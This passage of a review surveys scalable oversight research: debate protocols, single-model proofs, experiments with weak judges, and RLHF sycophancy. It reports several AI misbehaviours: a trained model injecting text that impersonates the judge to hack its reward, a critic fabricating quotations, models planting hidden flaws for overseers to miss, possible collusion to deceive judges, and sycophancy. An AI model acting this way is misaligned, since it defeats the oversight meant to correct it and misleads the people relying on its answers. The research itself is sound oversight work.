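In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. An error in how they defined stability undermined the main theorem, and three new co-authors found and fixed it. The corrected version is by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice is now the prover, who breaks a claim into parts, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely the parts are to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

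1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states a probability that the right answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the main claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
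5. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes each time, until a person can judge the remaining claim. The person's verdict then replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a 0% probability of being true. He gives each part a 90% probability, since he says exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be that one. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the part is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. In the older protocol she would have won nine times out of ten.

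Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her from gaining much from false answers on average and takes only moderately more computation than hers. Bob's probabilities can be wrong, as long as Alice can't find a consistent error in them.

An honest Alice may have trouble with the same tactic. Suppose all ten parts are true and she knows it, but a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. His probability for the main claim is wrong by 100 percentage points, but his probability for each part is wrong by only 10. If each part again has ten parts, he can spread the error more thinly, and after five levels the error in each part is 100,000 times smaller than the error in the main claim.

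The protocol therefore works better for arguments that don't depend on every part. A step is ρ-stable if the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρε whenever each subclaim's is at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To cast full doubt on the majority verdict, Bob has to give each favourable study about a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. His error shrinks by no more than a factor of 4 at each level, however many studies there are.

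Any step with ten subclaims is 10-stable, because the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Stability therefore helps only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims. If Bob challenged parts at random over five levels with ten parts each, he would need around 100,000 debates to find a single hidden flaw. With ρ = 4, on the order of 4^5 (about 1,000) debates would be enough to give a useful training signal.

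An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, but Bob can stop a dishonest Alice without relying on stability. If the only argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects it, which makes the protocol less useful but no less safe. Long mathematical proofs are typically rejected for this reason, since one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a program that checks formal proofs.

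The safety half of the theorem also has conditions. The theorem proves that a good Bob exists, but the proof constructs him with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find him in some other way. The bound on the size of his computation also contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can use only a few at a time. Finally, the guarantee implies only that lying doesn't increase Alice's reward on average, so she may still gain from lying in a particular debate.

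### How little the judge has to read

These protocols are meant to save human time, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much. It measures debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the debaters' statements and the input combined, to decide correctly.

A circuit is a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. Suppose a circuit has 2^40 gates, or about 1.1 trillion. Alice claims that its final output is 0, and Bob claims that it is 1. In a cross-examination, Alice first writes down the value of every gate, which takes about 137 gigabytes. Bob then names one gate where he says she is wrong. The judge reads 40 bits to identify it, since 40 bits are enough to number all the gates. The judge then reads Alice's value for that gate (one bit) and the values of its two inputs (two bits),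 for a total of 43 bits, and checks whether the gate's value follows from its inputs.

If the output is 0, Alice can write down the correct values, and every gate Bob could name will pass. If the output is 1 and she writes 1 for the last gate, Bob points to it and wins because she has admitted that the output is 1. If she writes 0 instead, some gate must be wrong given its inputs, because a record correct at every gate would end in the correct output. Bob names that gate and the judge rules for him.

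The same argument works for any circuit. The judge never needs to read more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, plus three, so doubling the number of gates adds one bit to this limit. Alice and Bob can debate the judge's own calculations in the same way, with Alice writing them out and Bob looking for an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

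Their conclusion that a million-bit input needs only about 20 queries, whatever the problem, is too optimistic. Twenty is the lower bound when the answer depends on every bit of the input. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, and is 43 for a million-bit input and a circuit with a trillion gates.

The figure of 43 bits also leaves out most of the work. Alice has to evaluate over a trillion gates, and Bob has to check her record to find the one she got wrong. The judge must know how the circuit is wired to look up the right two inputs. If Bob can't find the error, reading 43 bits doesn't help the judge.

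### Proofs from a single model

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. A developer who distrusts one model may have no reason to trust the other, especially if both come from the same training process. Several methods use a single model instead.

In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, which lets a prover with plenty of data help a verifier with little. Suppose a company says that its rule for detecting fraud is wrong 12% of the time, and that no other rule of the same type does much better. The verifier can confirm the 12% with a few hundred labelled cases. Confirming that no other rule does much better is harder, because that claim covers every rule the company didn't choose. Goldwasser and her colleagues found one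 class of rules for which checking such a claim takes far fewer examples than finding a good rule, and another for which it takes nearly as many. The verifier still needs some correctly labelled data of its own.

In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed models that prove their own correctness. Such a model learns to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is right. For example, when asked for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, the model answers 21 and adds the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462 and that (−3 × 1,071) + (7 × 462) = 21. Any common divisor of 1,071 and 462 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 21.

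The verifier rejects wrong answers from every possible prover, while the model only has to prove its correct answers most of the time. This guarantee is more useful than high average accuracy because the user learns which individual answers are right. However, it only works for problems that already have an interactive proof, and most questions about the world don't.

Chen and colleagues extend single-model proofs to tasks that depend on an oracle, such as human judgement or a database. No method can do this efficiently for every such task, because if changing any one of a million human judgements could change the final answer, the verifier would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong. To make the verifier accept a false result, the model then has to falsify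 more than that share of the judgements, and the verifier can catch this by checking a random sample. If the model would have to falsify 30% of the judgements, a random sample of 80 has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing all the false ones.

Sampling is not enough when later questions depend on earlier answers, since the verifier must also check that the model asked the right questions. A model can adjust each reply to fit the last one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with an advantage people have over AI systems, the ability to save and restore a model's state. The model first works out a long proof but doesn't send it. The verifier asks for one piece, restores the model to the moment after it finished the proof, and asks for another. Because the model has no memory of the earlier question, it can't adapt its answers,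 and the effect is the same as if it had written the proof down in advance.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on tasks in which an image classifier votes many times on which digit a picture shows, and the majority decides. The largest task had 2^26 (about 67 million) votes. The verifier checked about 80 of them and took an eighth as long as counting all the votes directly, but the model took about 60 times as long as a direct count. Below about seven million votes, the verifier would have been faster doing the whole task itself. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority from a random sample without the model's help.

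These figures don't include all the resources needed. For most circuits, the verifier first has to process the whole circuit once, although it can reuse the result for later inputs. The analysis also assumes that saving and restoring the model takes no resources, which may be unrealistic for a large model. The guarantee fails completely if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, as it might with internet access or a shared file system.

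### When the person checking makes mistakes

Debate theorems usually treat human judgements as correct by definition, or as random in a known way. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead consider a person who questions one model and sometimes botches the checks. For each check, they use two numbers. The first, q, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check properly. The second, c, is a lower limit on the chance that the person does it properly. Even if every botched check lets the claim through, a false claim passes with probability at most

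1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies a running score of the evidence for the claim by 1 divided by this number. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if any check fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the risk below δ whatever the model says, even if it adapts its replies to the questions. If the claim is true, the chance that the person accepts it is at least the product, over all the checks, of c and the chance that the model gives an adequate reply.

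More checks therefore protect against false claims but give a true one more chances to fail. In one of their examples, an organiser reviews a conference schedule by checking requirements at random, such as that a certain speaker isn't due in two rooms at once. Suppose there are 100 requirements and a bad schedule may break only one. A flawless random check then catches the fault 1% of the time, and the organiser would need 299 of them to bring the risk of missing it below 5%. Checking every requirement once would take 100 checks and leave no risk. If the organiser also gets 5% of the checks wrong, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule after 299 checks is practically zero. Random checks save work only if a false claim has to be wrong in many places, which is why Chen and colleagues need robustness.

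Questioning does better on a matrix product. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying the matrices by hand with five rounds of Freivalds' random test, allowing a 5% risk of accepting a wrong product and a 10% risk of rejecting a right one. Five rounds meet both limits, with risks of at most 3.3% and 8.9%. Multiplying by hand has a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product, which is over the limit, because one long calculation gives people more chances to make mistakes. These numbers depend on how demanding each task is assumed to be, and multiplying by hand would also meet both limits if it were half as demanding as they assume. Experiments are needed to test whether people make few enough mistakes for such a guarantee.

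### What the judge must be able to settle

Unlike the theorems about debate, those about learned verifiers need no honest opponent or trusted judge, only enough correctly labelled examples. But the simplest of them limit only the average error, while a sound interactive proof limits the chance of error for each claim, whatever the prover tries. A dishonest prover can still improve its odds by retrying, but another 20 questions about the flags would reduce its chance of success on each try from one in a million to one in a trillion.

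That protection disappears if the judge is a learned verifier with a good average score. If the verifier accepts any step that contains "by symmetry", like the one in the earlier example, Alice only needs to put those words in her one false step. Bob points to the error, but the judge rules against him. Alice chooses where to put the error, so the judge has to be reliable on the steps a dishonest debater would choose, not just on typical ones.

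With a reliable judge, debate can also help detect a model that hallucinates. If a model wrongly claims that the ferry sails every day, a detector with access to the real timetable may have to check it day by day. In a debate, the opposing debater names a day without a sailing, and the judge checks only that day. But if the opposing debater names no day, the judge learns only that this debater found no error.

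In each of these cases, the judge can settle the last small step. When the judge can't, the earlier argument about two worlds that look the same also applies to debate. Suppose a claim is true in one world and false in the other, but the judge would give the same answer to every final question in both. Alice defends the claim and Bob attacks it, so Alice is honest in the first world and Bob in the second. If a liar can say anything that an honest debater could say, each debater can make the same statements in both worlds. The judge then has the same transcript and final answers in both worlds and gives the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

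Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this construction in one of their proofs. They take two inputs that differ in a single bit but have opposite correct answers, and build one transcript that could have come from an honest debater on either input. A judge who doesn't read that bit must be wrong about one of the inputs.

The colour-blind harbour master can't see whether the flags' colours differ, but the argument doesn't apply there because a lying model can't imitate an honest one. To name the right flag 20 times, a model has to see a difference, and it can't prepare its answers because the harbour master hides the coin tosses. Questions can therefore reveal something the judge can't observe directly, as long as the answers depend on the disputed fact and the judge can tell whether they are right.

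The first example is the mathematical claim that there are 41,203,088,796 primes up to 2^40. The judge couldn't count them by hand, but any false count must be wrong about some part of the range. If Bob can count too, he can pick a half with a wrong count in each round. After 40 rounds of halving, only a single number is left, and the judge can tell a false count from the true one by testing whether that number is prime.

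Debate can't settle some historical claims. On 14 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright tossed a coin to decide who would first try to fly their aeroplane, and Wilbur won. Suppose Alice claims that the coin landed heads. If no surviving record mentions which side came up, every document the judge could consult would be the same either way. The debaters may know more history than the judge and argue well about which side Wilbur usually called, but the judge still can't check how the coin fell. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin that nobody reveals. The best result is for one debater to argue that the answer can't be known, which their rules would reward.

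The claim that Wilbur won the toss is easier to debate. Alice can point to the line in the diary where Orville wrote this, and the judge can read it without searching the rest of the Wrights' papers. But this establishes only what Orville wrote. If he had recorded the wrong winner and no other evidence survived, the debate would end the same way.

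## Experiments in which weaker judges oversee stronger models

The debate theorems assume a judge who can settle the last small step of a debate and debaters skilled enough to lead the judge to it. Experimenters test these assumptions on questions whose answers they know. They have stronger models argue about each question and count how often a weaker judge picks the right answer.

### People and AI models as judges

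In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran such debates with 507 people and eight AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. In one debate, one copy argued that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the other argued that it only supported exploratory research. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

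Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, so the opposing arguments were the only new information they had for the second choice. For comparison, other judges took part in a consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model.

People chose correctly 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With consultancy, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may just be a recovery from an unusually low start. Its final accuracy was only nine points above the consultancy group's, which could easily be chance with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other. Accuracy also rose in two more groups that read a debate before discussing it with others. Across all three debate groups, it rose from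 about 48% to about 59%, so debate probably did help, though people still picked the false statement about two times in five.

Results for the AI judges varied widely:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
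| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The paper's title is therefore a little unfair to the AI judges. Most of them answered most questions correctly before the debates, which left little to correct, and all but Gemma in this table were much more accurate than the people afterward. Gemma's result is worrying because it chose the false statement slightly more often than the true one after the debates, so for this judge lying was not harder than refuting a lie, contrary to what Irving and colleagues had hoped.

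To give the AI judges more to correct, Carro and colleagues prompted some of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. Among these judges, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may just have been following instructions.

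### Evidence the judge hasn't read

In earlier experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a design in which the judge answers a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without having read it. The debaters have read the story and can show the judge quotes that the system certifies as genuine. The story comes from a reading-comprehension test, so the experimenters have an answer key.

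This design is close to the theorem about how few bits a judge has to read, because the judge can rely on each quoted line without seeing the rest of the story. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges who could not see the story did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive.

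Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Some of the earlier gain therefore came from finding evidence rather than judging it better. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy and with judges who answered alone, including on mathematics, coding and logic tasks where nothing was hidden. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone on those tasks.

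*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) supports the same conclusion. Training models to win debates made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, and training consultants made no difference. But a judge who read two consultants arguing for opposite answers, neither of whom saw the other's case, was almost as accurate as a judge who read a debate. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other or the judge wasn't using the refutations, and the theorems about debate depend on refutation.

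### Judges who don't do the final check

Elasky and colleagues tested judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. A weaker judge with access to the whole problem and solution then decided whether the solution was right. Automatic tests or hidden answers showed whether the judge was correct. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its own solution and there was no critic.

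Each judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no clear difference in the other two.

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The theorems require the judge to test the last step, but with a critic present this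 judge mostly took the critic's objection on trust and summarised it.

Five pairings are too few to show which of these differences matters. The judges in the two failed pairings were also small models, and a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), describes the same split in terms of a minimum ability that the judge needs. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. Further rounds changed hardly any verdicts, although in theory each extra turn lets a judge decide harder questions.

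Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which a single model-written critique helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise. These two effects may cancel out, so a better critic doesn't guarantee better oversight.

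People also sometimes make mistakes in the final check, which is a problem for any protocol that ends by showing a person one small claim. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each person saw only one step of a longer argument. The group flagged some invalid arguments, but people disagreed so much about single steps that their combined verdict was unreliable.

In a preliminary experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026), 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 before answering two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who questioned it and 73% for those who also read a short argument for each answer. In a larger study with GPT-4, people checked the model's answers by doing online research and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

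Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for a fallible checker holds only if each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim. Unrestricted questioning and web search have no such known minimum, so Recchia and colleagues' results don't contradict the theorem, but they do show how much work it takes to satisfy its conditions.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known positive result from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model scored higher than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That would raise their scores, but it would not protect them against a model whose knowledge exceeds theirs on every subject.

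### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but the experiments so far mostly used it to judge finished answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems.

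In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and earned the share of the reward that Alice didn't. Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

The baseline model learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Under debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and then stayed near its peak. A model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model.

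The two-point difference between the peaks is small, and Kenton and colleagues say they overestimated its certainty because they counted repeated attempts at one problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy held up, because without known answers a developer can't tell when the baseline has peaked and would probably train past it.

The debaters did not play as the theorems suggest they should. Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right, but later he rarely did, even when the prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. He found real gaps in the reasoning, but he also quibbled over wording. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 50 to 150 words. They think debaters will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. When they weakened the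 judge by taking away its written reasoning, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution.

Alice still became more accurate with this weakened judge, and more so when she could reply to Bob. This may be because a correct solution remains her best defence, even against a dishonest critic. Training also restored her accuracy when her prompt told her to give wrong answers. But this result is weaker than the theorems' guarantee that the judge's verdicts will be right, since many of the verdicts here were wrong.

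Another experiment suggests that honest criticism didn't win out because convincing this judge of the truth was harder than knowing it. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the right answers, rewarding him for leading the judge to the correct verdict. He learned slowly, although he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when he acted as the judge.

It isn't clear whether the critic has to be trained. The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and up to 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Choosing the most effective critiques made no clear further difference. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained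 critic was no better than none. I would give their finding more weight, because Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems and selecting from a fixed set of texts can't produce tactics that develop over many rounds of training.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the two sides of prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to stop Alice from hiding a flaw among many subclaims. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages with known answers, and larger models judged the final subclaims. The estimator received the larger models' verdicts on its subclaims as training labels but didn't improve. Its accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

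The theorem leaves open whether training can find a good estimator. Guan and Hou argue that their experiment failed for structural reasons and not because of scale, but the evidence doesn't support this. Their largest model trained for only 120 rounds, and models this small struggled to break a claim into sensible parts, so the experiment never reached the stage of testing hidden flaws.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

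A weaker overseer can also supply only labels, without arguments or questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, many of them wrong. GPT-4 still outperformed the weaker model. With an extra training term that reinforced its confident answers even when they contradicted the labels, it often came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The researchers measured accuracy against the benchmarks' own answers.

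They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, it has recovered half the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculated their 45% in a similar way, using their baseline's score in place of the supervisor's.

In the problem of the two reporters, a student that copied its supervisor's mistakes would be like the reporter that gives the answers people would believe. GPT-4 partly avoided copying them in this experiment. The theory leaves open whether training can favour the truth over flawed labels, and this result is evidence that it can. The evidence is weaker for human labels, because GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of text by people who knew the answers, and human mistakes may be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4. Later work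 has tried to improve the labels themselves. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Lang and colleagues that trains the weak supervisor on arguments from stronger debaters.

Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained both the judge and the stronger model in a prover-verifier game. A small verifier learned to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. A larger model wrote the solutions, either as a "helpful" prover giving correct ones or as a "sneaky" prover giving convincing wrong ones. The verifier judged from the written solution alone, and its training labels came from known answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, this training also made solutions easier for people to check when they had little time.

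Training a verifier against a sneaky prover partly addresses the weakness of training it on a fixed source of examples, because the prover keeps supplying errors that the verifier misses. But this training covers only the tricks that the prover finds, so no number of rounds establishes soundness against every possible prover.

### How the gap in ability affects oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how oversight changes as models improve. In four games, they gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent trying to get past the overseer. Under the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven.

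In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and answered questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA after reading opposing arguments. More capable models were better judges but not noticeably better at winning as debaters. This is encouraging because the theorems allow a debater to be far more powerful than the judge. On one of the other question sets, though, greater capability made little difference in either role.

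The results were less favourable when the opponent had to hide a flaw in a program and the overseer had to spot it. Models' success at planting flaws rose faster with general ability than their success at finding them. Stronger models didn't hide their flaws any better, but they more often wrote flaws that worked.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversaw a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games, with lower chances for larger gaps.

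Adding an intermediate overseer can lower the chance of successful oversight. Suppose each extra Elo point of general ability adds one point of skill at the oversight game, and the overseer starts 400 points behind. It wins 9% of the time. An intermediate model splits this into two games, each with a 200-point gap. The overseer in each game has a 24% chance of winning, so the chance of winning both is 6%. If the game favours overseers enough to cancel the 400-point gap, the same split raises the chance of success from 50% to 58%. The design of the game therefore matters more than the number of steps.

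These estimates come from models playing roles in short games. The debaters opposed each other as instructed, but Engels and colleagues note that more advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Mistakes that models share

Two debaters can mislead a judge without cooperating if they both believe the same falsehood. In the debate about counting primes, Bob couldn't have pointed out Alice's mistake if he had made it too. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Alice and Bob were a single network with two sets of instructions, so they could well have shared mistakes. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy under debate levelled off below that of the model trained on right answers, but shared mistakes could be part of the reason.

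Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently on 20% of questions, a majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If they all err on the same questions, the vote is still wrong on 20%.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges that discussed a debate after reading it. Prompts gave some judges on each panel a true belief about the topic and the others a false one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, and slightly lowered the accuracy of the panels of identical copies. Enlarging panels from three judges to seven had no reliable effect.

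The prompts for the mixed panels also included a variety of invented personal backgrounds, so using different models may not account for all of the improvement. The results show how panels handle a shared mistake but don't measure how often models share one in ordinary use, because the experimenters planted the false beliefs. For people, independent voting worked best. Combining individual votes on a debate raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, and discussion added nothing to what people had gained from reading the debate.

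### Questions with known answers

All these experiments need an answer key, so they use tasks whose answers somebody can work out and check, such as mathematics problems, programs and questions about a story. A debate about such a task can usually end in a step that a careful judge could settle. The experiments therefore leave out the questions whose debates are least likely to end this way. Success in judging competition mathematics is weak evidence that a judge could assess a forecast or a new scientific theory, where there may be no last step to check.

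Hiding the answer from the judge imitates a judge who knows less than the debaters, but this difficulty remains because the experimenters still know the answer and can adjust the design until it works. Kenton and colleagues added a word limit after seeing Bob win almost every debate, and they could confirm that the limit worked because they could measure accuracy. On questions that nobody can answer, a high win rate for Bob might mean that he was fooling the judge or that Alice was usually wrong.

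When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the arguments exposed mistakes in the answer key, where the tests didn't match the written task. A judge who followed the better argument in such a case would have lost marks.

When there is no answer key, researchers sometimes treat a stronger model's judgments as the truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did this to compare types of AI judges used in training. Models trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict scored well with the stronger "gold-standard" model. They did so by learning to write adversarial outputs that AI judges rated highly, including on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark that the models had not trained on.

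## Fact-checkers, human graders and proof checkers in use

The experiments with weaker judges needed someone to write an answer key, and developers who train and test models for ordinary use also need a way to judge answers. They use paid raters, subject experts, test programs, search engines and proof checkers, which vary widely in accuracy.

### What a preference label records

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a rater reading two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers raters picked. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores.

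*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what this procedure does when a user states a false belief. In the usual version, the first answer's score minus the second's equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. Suppose a user wrongly believes that the ferry sails on Wednesday, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the error. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the agreeing answer scores higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

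Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. If raters mildly prefer answers that agree with the user, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training agrees 27% of the time at β = 1 and about 66% of the time at β = 5.

Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without training making the model agree more. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the direction of the change under weak training depends on the average log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose the model has ten equally likely ways to correct the user. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of the first nine corrections 55% of the time, but they prefer the tenth correction to the agreeing answer 95% of the time. The average is then about −0.11,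 so weak training moves the model towards correcting the user.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake than to answers that correct it. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and added a wrong suggestion from the user. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model agree with the user more often on those prompts, and less often on the others.

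On about a third of these prompts, then, the reward is higher for wrong answers, whereas Karbasi and colleagues' theorem on negative examples requires correct labels. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this, because they would only give a more exact estimate of what raters like. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with rewards from unit tests or proof checkers, which favour wrong answers only if somebody specified the check badly. A preference reward may favour them because it accurately reproduces the raters' choices. Karbasi and colleagues' claim that their theorem supports RLHF therefore holds for raters who look up the facts and mark errors, but not for raters who pick the answer they would rather receive.

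Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer. In the ferry example, the penalty is the same 0.41. But it applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so the trainer must already know which beliefs are false, and the preferences don't provide that information.

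### How stable the ratings are

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare pieces of text and then secretly swapped their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, but people evidently held them weakly. Wu also deliberately corrupted training labels, and had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of them before the reward signal fell by half. This suggests some protection against occasional labeling mistakes. But the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it would not have noticed the damage.

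When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from data on whether responses were harmful, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). Harm ratings depend on values, so labels for plain facts may well be more stable.

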